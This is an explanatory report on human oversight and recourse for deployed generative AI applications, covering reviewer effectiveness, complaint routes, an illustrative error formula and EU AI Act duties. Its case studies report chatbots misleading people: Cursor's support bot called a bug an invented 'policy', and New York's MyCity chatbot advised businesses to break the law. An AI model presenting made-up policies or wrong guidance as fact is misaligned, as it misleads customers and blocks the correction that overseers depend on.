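# Human oversight and recourse in deployed generative AI applications: what they require and how testers assess them

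## What human oversight and recourse mean in a generative AI application

Generative AI applications use a trained model to produce text, images or other content in response to people's requests. Many can also send messages, change records or move money. These applications will sometimes make mistakes, which human oversight and recourse are meant to address. Human oversight means assigning people to monitor an AI application and intervene to prevent or limit harm. Recourse gives affected people a way to contest an outcome, reach someone with authority and get the outcome corrected.

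Human oversight and recourse both predate AI. Researchers have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories, and complaint procedures existed before software did. Language models add new difficulties. They can state a false answer as fluently as a true one, and an application that can use tools may complete several actions based on one misread sentence before anybody looks.

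### The application is more than the model

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent distinction between a model and a system. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and an architecture (the structure that the numbers fit into). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, makes much the same distinction. On this reasoning, the European Commission considers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, typically to be systems because they usually have some kind of interface.

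The distinction between an application and its underlying model can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led it to produce the material.

The term "system" is a little narrow for discussing oversight and recourse, because a list of software components leaves out people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) counts the people who work with the AI and the organisation's rules and procedures as part of what needs overseeing. In this wider sense, an application includes the model, its prompts (the standing instructions it receives), its data sources and tools, the staff behind it and the channels for complaints.

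An invented example helps distinguish these parts. A retail bank offers customers an assistant in its mobile app. The bank rents a language model from a supplier and adds written instructions, its fee schedule and access to the customer's account records. The assistant answers questions, blocks cards and files payment disputes, which are requests to reverse a card payment that the customer says was wrong. It refunds fees of up to €50 on its own but can only propose larger refunds, which a bank employee approves or refuses. Service centre employees take over conversations that the assistant passes to them, and a separate complaints desk answers people who think the bank has treated them wrongly.

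The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the application into use. Employees who check the assistant's outputs or proposed actions are reviewers, and the customers who type to it are users. An affected person need not be a user. A shop may lose a payment because the assistant filed a groundless dispute, and a joint account holder may have her card declined after a chat that only her husband took part in. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on AI in the public sector, describes contestability broadly enough to cover such cases, since human operators, the subjects of decisions and third parties can all be challengers. The tester checks whether the oversight and recourse arrangements work, and may be a colleague of the people who built the application or an outsider. Gaube and colleagues point out that these are roles, and that one person can fill several of them.

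The bank also relies on other firms. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the suppliers of infrastructure, data, models and intermediary services that an AI product may depend on. When something goes wrong, the firm facing the customer can blame the model supplier, and the supplier can blame how the firm integrated the model, while the harmed person goes from one support channel to another. That is a practical reason to assign both duties to the deployer, the one party the customer can usually identify.

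Testing practice does not yet fully reflect this wider view. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, much current work examines the safety of models rather than the reliability of whole applications, although connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems creates more places where things can fail. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, focuses on the application. It combines output testing, which judges the application's outputs without examining how it produces them, with component testing, which examines its internal parts. At the invented bank, neither would reveal that the complaints desk cannot open the assistant's chat logs unless the tester counted the desk as a component.

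### Oversight as assigned work

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as "deliberate" work aimed at sufficiently reducing the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. Technology may support these people, and the work is often spread across an organisation.

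The word "deliberate" excludes chance discoveries. A bank clerk who notices an odd refund while looking for something else has helped the bank, but nobody assigned her the task, trained her for it or gave her time for it, and she may not be there next week. It also matters that the work is spread out. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs; systemic oversight, in which developers, for example, study patterns over many cases and redesign or retrain the system; and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual obligations.

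*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. It describes oversight as supervision of a system by at least one natural person, typically with authority to influence the system's operations or effects, and excludes performance monitoring and engineering decisions. The wider definition seems more useful to a tester of a deployed application, because an oversight arrangement can fail even when the reviewer does her job well. For example, she may correct the same wrong fee forty times and have nobody to report it to.

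Under the wider definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. Written procedures and the number of people assigned to oversight are therefore very weak evidence that it is effective. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to reduce the likelihood or severity of harm, each more demanding than the one before.

In a handover, people take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. A handoff, also called escalation, is the transfer of a single case from the application to a person. For example, a customer tells a bank's assistant that her husband has died and his card is still being charged. The assistant passes her to an employee, who needs enough of the details to continue without making her repeat them.

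Error detection is harder because the application may give no sign of trouble. The reviewer has to notice that a dispute form that looks correct names the wrong payment, then decide whether to override it, which means replacing the application's output with a human decision before the output takes effect. Success depends on how visible the error is, how well the reviewer can spot it and how well the available intervention works.

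Synergy means that people and AI together do better than either would alone. It requires reviewers to correct wrong outputs and leave sound ones alone. A reviewer who catches every bad refund but also refuses many good ones has achieved error detection but not synergy, and the customers she wrongly refused don't get the money they were owed.

### What a reviewer needs in order to be effective

Sterz and colleagues derive four conditions that a human overseer must meet from the aim of reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a harm only if some available action would avert it, she knows about the danger and the action, she can carry the action out, and she wants to.

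Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. People who can only observe lack it, as do people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" option on the bank's refund screen would be a pseudo-option if it recorded the reviewer's objection after the money had been sent.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effects they would have. This knowledge need not be perfect, but a reviewer who sees only the assistant's two-line summary of a dispute, and none of the customer's messages, cannot tell whether the assistant has confused two payments.

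A reviewer has self-control when she can choose any course of action open to her and carry it out. Intoxication or severe lack of sleep would take that away, and a poorly designed job can too. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles and has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander, which is the fault of whoever designed the job.

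Fitting intentions are those that suit the overseer's role, above all the intention to reduce risk while giving other people's interests their due. Overseers may lack them because of ill will or, more commonly, because of role conflict. For example, a hiring manager may have to find the best candidates and also correct the system's unfairness, when the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper. At the bank, a bonus for cases closed per hour would similarly weaken the intention to reduce risk.

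The conditions can fail together. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades on two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. On Sterz and colleagues' account, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, weakens every condition except causal power. Sensible-looking rules can also backfire. For example, a reviewer who must write a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because she cannot yet explain her doubt.

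Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with blame. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, and that an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. On this view, a reviewer given a button that does nothing is not morally responsible for a refund she failed to stop, whatever her job description says. Consistent with this view, participants in an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash when they had no meaningful choice than participants who had one. But the experiment concerns how responsible people feel, and a reviewer could feel powerless and still catch errors.

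A reviewer's effectiveness is a matter of degree. Calling her effective means judging her effective enough for her setting, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is enough. Approving a €60 refund requires less effective oversight than approving a cancer diagnosis.

### What recourse requires

Machine-learning researchers use "recourse" in a different sense. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) explains that "algorithmic recourse" assumes that a decision is correct and advises the person how to change her situation to get a better one, for example by paying off her outstanding loans. Contestability presumes that the decision may be wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it. Suppose that the bank's assistant charges a customer a low-balance fee by mistake and then tells her how much money to keep in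 the account to avoid the next one. That advice is algorithmic recourse, but it doesn't refund the mistaken fee.

For complaints, recourse means contestability that leads to a correction. Hopkins and colleagues, however, use "recourse" only for halting a harm, "repair" for correcting it, and "reparation" for compensation. Pi and Proctor (2025), in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, treat recourse, remedy and contestability as interchangeable and group them under "redress".

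Pi and Proctor divide the claimant's path into four steps: starting the process, choosing an avenue, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. These steps may overlap or repeat. A deployer must provide six things to support this path, and a case can fail at any one of them even if the other five go well.

To seek recourse, the affected person must first know that AI was involved. Pittsburgh began using a predictive policing algorithm in February 2017. The public learned of it from an academic paper in October 2018, and until then nobody could have contested its role. The bank's customers know they are chatting with an assistant, but the shop that loses a payment probably sees only a notice with the bank's name.

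A person who wants to contest a decision must then find a way to do so. When customers alleged that the Apple Card set lower credit limits for women, one public complaint was that "no appeal worked". Pi and Proctor attribute such failures partly to unclear instructions and partly to incentives, since a company under no pressure has little reason to make complaining easy.

A route for recourse has to end at a person, so a complaint form that feeds back into the assistant does not qualify. But contact with a person is not enough by itself. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems or those behind them. In one, a user reported troubling advice from a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States, and a vice-president of the organisation accused the user of making it up. She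 withdrew the accusation only under public pressure.

That person needs the authority to change the outcome and the means to find out whether it should change. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) requires both. Whoever reconsiders a decision must have access to the record that the provider cannot revoke, and there must be a visible path from the decision to a remedy. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that give a decision-maker reason, by its own standards, to reconsider. Two of them, wrong stored data about the person and overlooked facts that would have settled the matter, apply directly to the bank. The third, disagreement between equally well-supported models, applies to systems that score people, although an assistant that gives opposite answers on the same facts is roughly equivalent.

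The answer must come within a reasonable time and include reasons. Idaho cut people's Medicaid support using a budgeting formula that it called a trade secret, so the plaintiffs argued that they had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. They won a court-ordered replacement in 2017, but Pi, Lichner and colleagues report that the state had still not fully carried it out fourteen years into the dispute. Delay also matters in smaller disputes, such as one over a bank fee, because a customer who cannot pay her rent this week gains little from a correct answer next quarter.

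Finally, the remedy has to correct every record that the mistake affected. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and went back to teachers' assessments, but this did not restore the opportunities that students had lost in the meantime. Pi and Proctor borrow the term "algorithmic imprint" for effects that outlast the algorithm. At the bank, one wrongly filed dispute may leave a reversed payment at the shop, a blocked card, a penalty fee and a fraud marker on the customer's file, so refunding the fee would still leave three effects to correct.

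Public evidence suggests that organisations communicate about harm far more often than they remedy it. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents and found communication from the responsible party in 51% of them, some form of remedy in 15% and compensation in 6%. The incidents come mostly from news reports, which miss unpublicised settlements, so the real share of remedies may be higher. A language model also did much of the coding, and its codes matched those of human coders for 87% of the actions in a sample. Neither limitation seems large enough to fully explain the gap between communication and remedy.

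### How the two differ, and where they meet

Oversight is the deployer's duty, and it can catch a mistake before it harms anyone. The customer doesn't have to do anything, and may never learn that a reviewer stopped a mistaken block on her card. Recourse usually comes after the harm, and the affected person has to start it, so it depends on her noticing the mistake, caring enough to challenge it, and persisting. Pi and Proctor similarly distinguish preventive from remedial measures, and argue that AI governance has focused heavily on prevention.

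Human oversight and recourse catch different mistakes, so neither can replace the other. Reviewers can protect people who would never complain, such as a customer who does not read her bank statements. But the bank's reviewers cannot see some errors. If the assistant refuses to dispute a payment because the records look normal, only the customer knows that she was in hospital that day and bought nothing.

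The boundary between oversight and recourse is not exact. Systemic oversight often learns from harm that has already happened, and complaints are among its better sources of information. A customer may also contest a card block within minutes, before it has done her any harm. Oversight can also make recourse harder. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that when a person makes the final decision on a machine's recommendation, anyone contesting the result must also understand how that person used the recommendation. If the assistant proposed an €80 refund and a reviewer refused it, the customer would need to ask for the reasons behind both the proposal and the refusal.

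Like a reviewer, the person who handles a customer's complaint needs power over the outcome, knowledge of the case, attention and the right intentions. A small bank might be tempted to give both jobs to one employee, who could then refuse a refund and later judge the complaint about that refusal.

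## Why missing oversight or recourse is a risk separate from model errors

An error rate is the share of cases that an application gets wrong. It does not show how many of those errors a reviewer stopped or how many the deployer corrected after a complaint. Two equally accurate applications can therefore result in very different amounts of harm.

### Counting the errors that nobody corrects

Suppose that the bank's assistant handles 10,000 cases in a month and gets 2% of them wrong. A competitor's assistant handles the same number of cases with the same error rate. A simple formula estimates how many errors stay uncorrected at each bank:

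U = N · e · (1 − s·c) · (1 − k·r·f)

- N is the number of cases and e is the error rate, so N·e is the number of errors.
- s is the share of errors that a reviewer looks at before they take effect, and c is the share of those that she catches.
- k is the share of affected people who complain, r is the share of complainants who reach a person with authority, and f is the share of those who then get a correction.

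The share of errors that reviewers stop is s × c, and the share of the remaining errors corrected through complaints is k × r × f.

The bank checks little of what its assistant does, and its customers find it hard to complain (s = 0.1, c = 0.6, k = 0.25, r = 0.5, f = 0.8). Its competitor does better at every step (s = 0.5, c = 0.8, k = 0.5, r = 0.9, f = 0.9). These values are illustrative, and the table rounds the results.

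| | The bank | Its competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 200 | 200 |
| Errors that a reviewer looks at | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that a reviewer catches | 12 | 80 |
| Errors that get past review | 188 | 120 |
| Complaints about those errors | 47 | 60 |
| Complaints that reach a person with authority | 24 | 54 |
| Complaints that end in a correction | 19 | 49 |
| Errors left uncorrected | 169 | 71 |

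To match its competitor without changing its reviewers or its complaints desk, the bank would have to cut its error rate from 2% to about 0.84%. Halving the rate to 1% would still leave about 85 uncorrected errors. If the bank kept the same model, copying only its competitor's review process would leave 108 uncorrected errors, and copying only its competitor's handling of complaints would leave 112.

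Because the shares multiply, one weak step limits what the others can achieve. The bank's reviewers look at only 20 of the 200 errors, so training them to catch every error they see would stop only eight more. Only a quarter of the bank's affected customers complain, so even a perfect complaints desk could fix at most a quarter of the errors that get past review. If the competitor closed its route to a person, making r zero, its uncorrected errors would rise from 71 to 120 while its error rate stayed at 2%.

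The formula's most misleading simplification is probably that it treats review and complaints as independent, when reviewers and customers are likely to miss the same errors. Suppose half of the competitor's errors are obvious, such as a fee charged twice, and half are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. Reviewers stop 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hard-to-notice ones. Complaints would correct 71% of the obvious errors and 10% of the hard-to-notice ones. The averages are the same as before, but about 90 errors now remain instead of 71.

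The formula also counts all errors equally, so a wrong €5 fee weighs as much as a card block that strands a customer abroad. A tester can address this by calculating the result separately for each kind of error. Delay is harder to include, because the formula counts a refund that arrives after a year as a full correction. It also treats each error as affecting one person and omits the harm reviewers do by refusing valid refunds.

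The values can also change together. If the number of cases doubles and the bank hires nobody, its reviewers must check a smaller share of cases or spend less time on each. A complaint that exposes a mistake in the fee schedule can lower the error rate for every later customer, but that month's figure does not include this benefit.

Some of the values are also hard to measure. A deployer can confuse s with the share of all outputs that reviewers check, but the two differ if reviewers see every large refund and most of the errors are in small fees. The share of people who complain, k, is even harder to measure because those who stay silent leave no complaint to count. Silence doesn't necessarily mean satisfaction. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports Citizens Advice research in which 14% of people who dealt with essential services without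 access to a human adviser gave up. These problems don't make the error rate a good measure of harm, because even a better formula would need values that an accuracy test doesn't supply.

### Three cases in which correction failed

Cases of this kind usually become public because correction failed, so they can show how it fails but give no idea how often.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns a bereavement fare, a reduced fare for people travelling because of a death in the family. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets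 because of the chatbot's error. Moffatt also telephoned the airline that day and learned roughly what the reduced fare would be, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel.

Air Canada then failed to correct the error. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February 2023. On 5 February Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept, but still didn't pay the refund. On 14 February 2024, a year after the admission, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in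 damages plus interest and tribunal fees.

In the formula's terms, Moffatt complained and reached a person, so the problem was either that person's authority or how they used it, and the decision doesn't show which. Updating the chatbot might have lowered the error rate for later passengers, but it would not have refunded Moffatt. The airline argued to the tribunal that it was not liable for information its chatbot provided. The tribunal rejected this, but a company that believes the argument has little reason to let its staff compensate customers for a chatbot's mistakes.

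The AI's mistake was itself a failure of recourse at Cursor, an AI coding tool made by Anysphere. In April 2025, customers found that Cursor was logging them out when they switched devices. Those who emailed customer support received a reply from "Sam" that described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that the policy did not exist and that Sam was an AI bot. As the story spread, users reported cancelling their subscriptions. A co-founder eventually acknowledged the wrong answer on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

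The original fault was apparently an ordinary software bug. Customers reported it to support, where a bot told them it was company policy. That reply probably discouraged further complaints, because customers who believed it had no reason to report the fault again. The co-founder corrected the claim only after a user had posted about the problem on Hacker News and Reddit. Another customer told Goldman that support had sent her the same canned reply several times about a different fault, until she stopped using the tool. Her account is weaker evidence, because she only suspected that AI had written the replies and the company did not respond to a request for comment.

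New York's city government knew about the errors of its MyCity chatbot and had the power to act on them. It had launched the chatbot in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners. In late March 2024, the news outlet The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling businesses to break the law. The Associated Press reported days later that Mayor Eric Adams had acknowledged that the answers were "wrong in some areas" but was keeping the tool online (*NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*, 2024). Adams said that the chatbot needed real-world experience to improve, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024).

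The city improved some of the chatbot's answers, appeared to limit the questions it would take, and told visitors not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to Kill the NYC AI Chatbot* (2026). The improved answers may have lowered the error rate, but the warning left the checking to business owners, many of whom had presumably come to the chatbot because they did not know the rules. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, under Adams's successor Zohran Mamdani and nearly two years after the first report. This case is mainly about oversight, because the city had learned of the errors from outside and still had to decide whether to intervene.

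### How frameworks classify the risk

Organisations that publish guidance on AI risk disagree about how to classify inadequate oversight and recourse. The MindForge Consortium's *Emerging Risks and Opportunities of Generative AI for Banks* separates them most clearly from model errors. The consortium, formed in 2023, includes the Monetary Authority of Singapore (the country's central bank and financial regulator), several large banks and three technology companies. The paper sorts the risks of generative AI into seven dimensions, and lists "inadequate human oversight" and "inadequate feedback and recourse mechanisms" as separate risks. It places hallucination, in which a model produces false or unsupported content, in a different dimension.

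The consortium defines inadequate oversight as too little human involvement to correct or intervene, either after a failure or when content is risky enough to need human validation. Inadequate recourse means that people affected by harmful or biased outputs have no mechanism for giving feedback or seeking recourse, and that the system's developers or owners face no consequences. The two definitions roughly match the two halves of the formula, although the formula doesn't cover consequences for developers, which are a matter of accountability.

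The consortium treats recourse less consistently than oversight. It places recourse under transparency and explainability in its summary table, but under accountability and governance, next to oversight, in its detailed list. The definition of the risk is also narrower than its name, because it covers only the absence of a mechanism and not an inadequate one, such as a complaints form that nobody answers. Read literally, the definition would not apply to Air Canada, which had a refund form and employees who replied to emails.

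The Global AI Assurance Pilot gave oversight and recourse much less attention, even though most of its deployers relied on human oversight. The AI Verify Foundation and its parent, IMDA, ran the pilot in Singapore, and between February and May 2025 they paired 17 deployers of generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Twelve of the 17 applications had a human in the loop, meaning a person took part in the immediate workflow. The other five had significant human involvement outside that workflow.

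Each deployer identified the risks that mattered most to it. The foundation charted the answers in eight categories, and neither oversight nor recourse was one of them. The categories were inaccuracy, breach of rules specific to the use case, content safety, reputation, unfair bias, security, inappropriate data disclosure, and inadequate transparency towards users.

The pilot's ground rules may be part of the explanation, because they required technical testing and excluded process compliance. Checking whether a complaints desk answers its letters is a test of process, and checking whether reviewers read what they approve arguably is too. The foundation did recommend observing where the person in the loop ignores or overrules an application's output, but as a way to work out what counts as a good or bad output. That makes the reviewer's judgement the standard for assessing the application,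 which works only if the reviewer is good at noticing mistakes.

The risk appeared on the organisers' list when the pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025. IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), a set of introductory slides, lists four risks from the consultation version of the Starter Kit: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. It separately lists "lack of appropriate level of human oversight/recourse" among considerations specific to each use case. The slides do not define an appropriate level or suggest a test for it. They also join oversight and recourse with a slash, although one can fail without the other. In Moffatt's case, an employee recognised the error but no refund followed.

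Like the pilot, the Sandbox is limited to technical testing, and it excludes "process governance". A tester in the programme could presumably still check whether the bank's assistant passes the right cases to an employee, because that depends on how the application behaves. Following a complaint through the bank's complaints desk would probably fall outside the programme, so testers can examine only part of a risk that the programme asks them to consider. Summaries also tend to omit recourse. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in its catalogue of AI policies, lists lack of human oversight among the risks the Sandbox covers but does not mention recourse.

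The January 2026 version of IMDA's Starter Kit instead treats human oversight as one of the factors that affect how likely its five main risks are. Those risks are the original four plus bias in decision making, and neither oversight nor recourse is among them. Harm is more likely when an application's outputs can trigger actions or decisions without meaningful human oversight. The volume of outputs is a separate factor, because reviewers who face too many are prone to lapses, automation bias and decision fatigue. An application therefore should not get a low likelihood score just because it has a reviewer.

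This is a sensible way to decide what to test first, but it means that the tester estimates the quality of oversight and may not measure it. The estimate can matter later because IMDA permits a lower threshold for a test when suitable safeguards come after the application's output. If that safeguard is a reviewer whom nobody has tested, the lower threshold is based on a guess. Recourse has no equivalent place in the scheme. IMDA's factors for judging severity cover the stakes of the domain, the people affected, whether the application faces the public, and its connections to other systems, but not whether an affected person can get a harm corrected. Yet a wrong fee that the bank refunds the same day is less severe than one it never refunds.

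### Whether this is a risk or a weak control

A risk manager might object that missing oversight is a missing control rather than a risk. A risk is something that could cause harm, a control reduces it, and a missing reviewer does not cause the wrong fee. IMDA's approach is consistent with this objection. So is the formula, because if the error rate is zero, the number of uncorrected errors is also zero, however bad the reviewers and the complaints desk are. A bank that lists wrong fees and poor oversight as separate risks and adds their scores counts the same harm twice.

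The objection is right that the terms in the formula multiply and that a score for wrong fees should not count weak review twice. But a bank could still need to test its oversight and recourse separately, because an accuracy test would not show how well they work.

Treating missing oversight or recourse as a separate risk also helps because the same reviewers and complaints desk may have to handle every kind of mistake, including wrong fees, groundless disputes and leaked account details. If the bank records oversight only as an adjustment to each of these risks, a general failure of review will appear as a small change in several places, and perhaps nobody will be responsible for fixing it. The remedies also differ, since a better model would reduce wrong fees but would not let the complaints desk open the assistant's chat logs.

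An application can also harm a customer when everything it tells them is true. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal commentary, points out that a chatbot may receive a message that invokes a legal right and fail to send it where it legally needs to go. For example, a customer tells her bank's assistant that she never made a certain payment. The assistant correctly explains how card disputes work but neither files a dispute nor passes her message to an employee, and the deadline for disputing the payment passes. A test of accuracy alone would mark the assistant's answer as correct. The missed handoff could reasonably be counted as another error, but testers would then have to check handoffs as well as answers to measure the error rate.

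Failed recourse can also add harm beyond the model's error. The chatbot's wrong answer led Moffatt to overpay, but it doesn't explain why the refund took fifteen months. After Air Canada admitted the mistake, Moffatt waited another year and had to bring a legal claim to get the money. The tribunal awarded $36.14 in interest for the whole period since the first refund request.

Having someone who tests for the problem and is responsible for fixing it matters more than what a bank calls it. A bank that prefers to classify oversight and recourse as controls can avoid double counting by scoring each harm once, using the detection and correction rates its testers measured.

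## What laws and standards require

A deployer's duties to provide working oversight and recourse are spread across AI law, data protection law, consumer law and, for a bank, payments law, and each covers only certain applications or decisions. The EU AI Act has the most detailed rules on human oversight, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply, and when they do they probably won't cover the bank's assistant. Older, less specific laws matter more for the assistant. In this example, the bank is based in the EU and also has customers in the UK and California, so it has to follow the rules of all three places.

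### When the AI Act's oversight rules apply

The Act's oversight duties apply to high-risk systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products covered by Annex I and systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's creditworthiness. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that helps customers complete a credit application is not high-risk, and neither is one that handles complaints after a credit decision, as long as it does not itself evaluate creditworthiness.

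Annex III does not list answering questions, blocking cards, filing disputes or proposing refunds, so the bank's assistant is probably not high-risk. The same is true of most general customer chatbots. If the assistant also assessed whether a customer could afford a larger overdraft, it would probably be evaluating creditworthiness, which could make it high-risk. Moving the assessment into a separate component would not change this, because the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat linked components as one system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision. Adding a reviewer would not change it either, because the classification depends on what the system is for. The final guidelines may differ.

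The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for Annex I systems a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Annex III duties to 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties to 2 August 2028. It cites delays in technical standards as one reason.

The high-risk rules will cover systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that launched an overdraft assistant in November 2027 and didn't change its design might never have to meet the oversight rules. Deployers often replace the underlying model, so whether the rules apply may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

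The Act also distinguishes deployers from providers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A bank that builds an assistant on a rented model and offers it under its own brand is probably both a provider and a deployer, with the duties of each.

Article 50 of the Act already covers the bank's assistant. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers to design systems that interact with people so that users learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is reasonably obvious, as DAC Beachcroft explains. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) points out that the Act's transparency duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. A tester can check for the notice by opening the chat as a new customer.

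### What Article 14 requires of a system's design

Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the bank builds the overdraft assistant, which proposes a limit for each customer and leaves an employee to approve it.

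Reviewers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies. Testers can check this by asking reviewers which customers the assistant assesses badly, perhaps those with irregular income, and by staging a sudden run of refusals to see whether reviewers notice. A manual in a shared folder is only weak evidence that reviewers can do these things.

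They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is the weakest item on the list, because a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve whatever she sees. A provider could plausibly comply with a warning on the screen and a page in the training material. Testers can check separately whether reviewers resist the bias by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the outputs.

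The ability to interpret outputs correctly is easier to check. A tester can show several reviewers the same outputs and ask each one what the outputs mean. Suppose the overdraft assistant displays "0.7" beside a customer's name. If some reviewers read this as the chance that she will repay and others as the chance that she will not, the display has failed, even if the number is accurate.

Reviewers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding an output means leaving it out of the decision, and reversing it means undoing it after it has taken effect. Testers can check this by having an ordinary reviewer do each of these on a test account and confirming that the account then shows her decision. If every override needed a manager's signature, it would be hard to argue that the reviewer could override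 the output in any particular situation.

Finally, reviewers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, using a stop button or something similar that halts it "in a safe state". The safe state matters for applications that take actions. For example, if a reviewer stops the overdraft assistant after it has cancelled a customer's old limit but before it has set the new one, the customer has no overdraft. To show compliance, a tester would need to confirm that the system takes no further action after the stop and that no customer is left with a change half made.

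Article 14's list only partly covers the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed. It covers causal power well and epistemic access fairly well, but it addresses self-control only through automation bias. It leaves out fitting intentions, so a bonus for fast approvals would not conflict with any of the five items. That may be reasonable in a rule about design, since a provider does not usually set the reviewers' pay. Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

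### What Article 26 requires of the deployer

From the same postponed dates, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Authority is the simplest of the four to test, because the tester can sit beside a reviewer and watch her try to refuse a proposal. Testers can also check training records, although attending a course does not show competence. The article does not define support, which plausibly includes enough time for each case and someone to ask about difficult ones. A schedule that gives a reviewer fifteen seconds per overdraft would be good evidence that she lacks support.

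Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must report serious incidents immediately. A tester can look for a named person with the power to suspend the system and a record of what that person did after the last serious warning. New York's slow response to the errors of its MyCity chatbot shows why these duties matter, although EU law did not apply there.

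Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. A tester can check this by asking for the log of a specific case from six months ago. But six months may be too short for recourse. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a customer can have up to 13 months to report a payment she did not authorise. If the bank had deleted her conversation with its assistant by then, neither she nor the complaints desk could show what the assistant had told her.

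Banks already subject to governance rules under financial services law meet the monitoring duty by following those rules, and they keep the logs with the documentation that financial law requires. A tester at a bank can therefore expect to find the evidence in the risk department's files, perhaps without AI in the headings.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This notice would reach some affected people who never use the application and so don't receive Article 50's chat notice.

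### The draft European standard on human oversight

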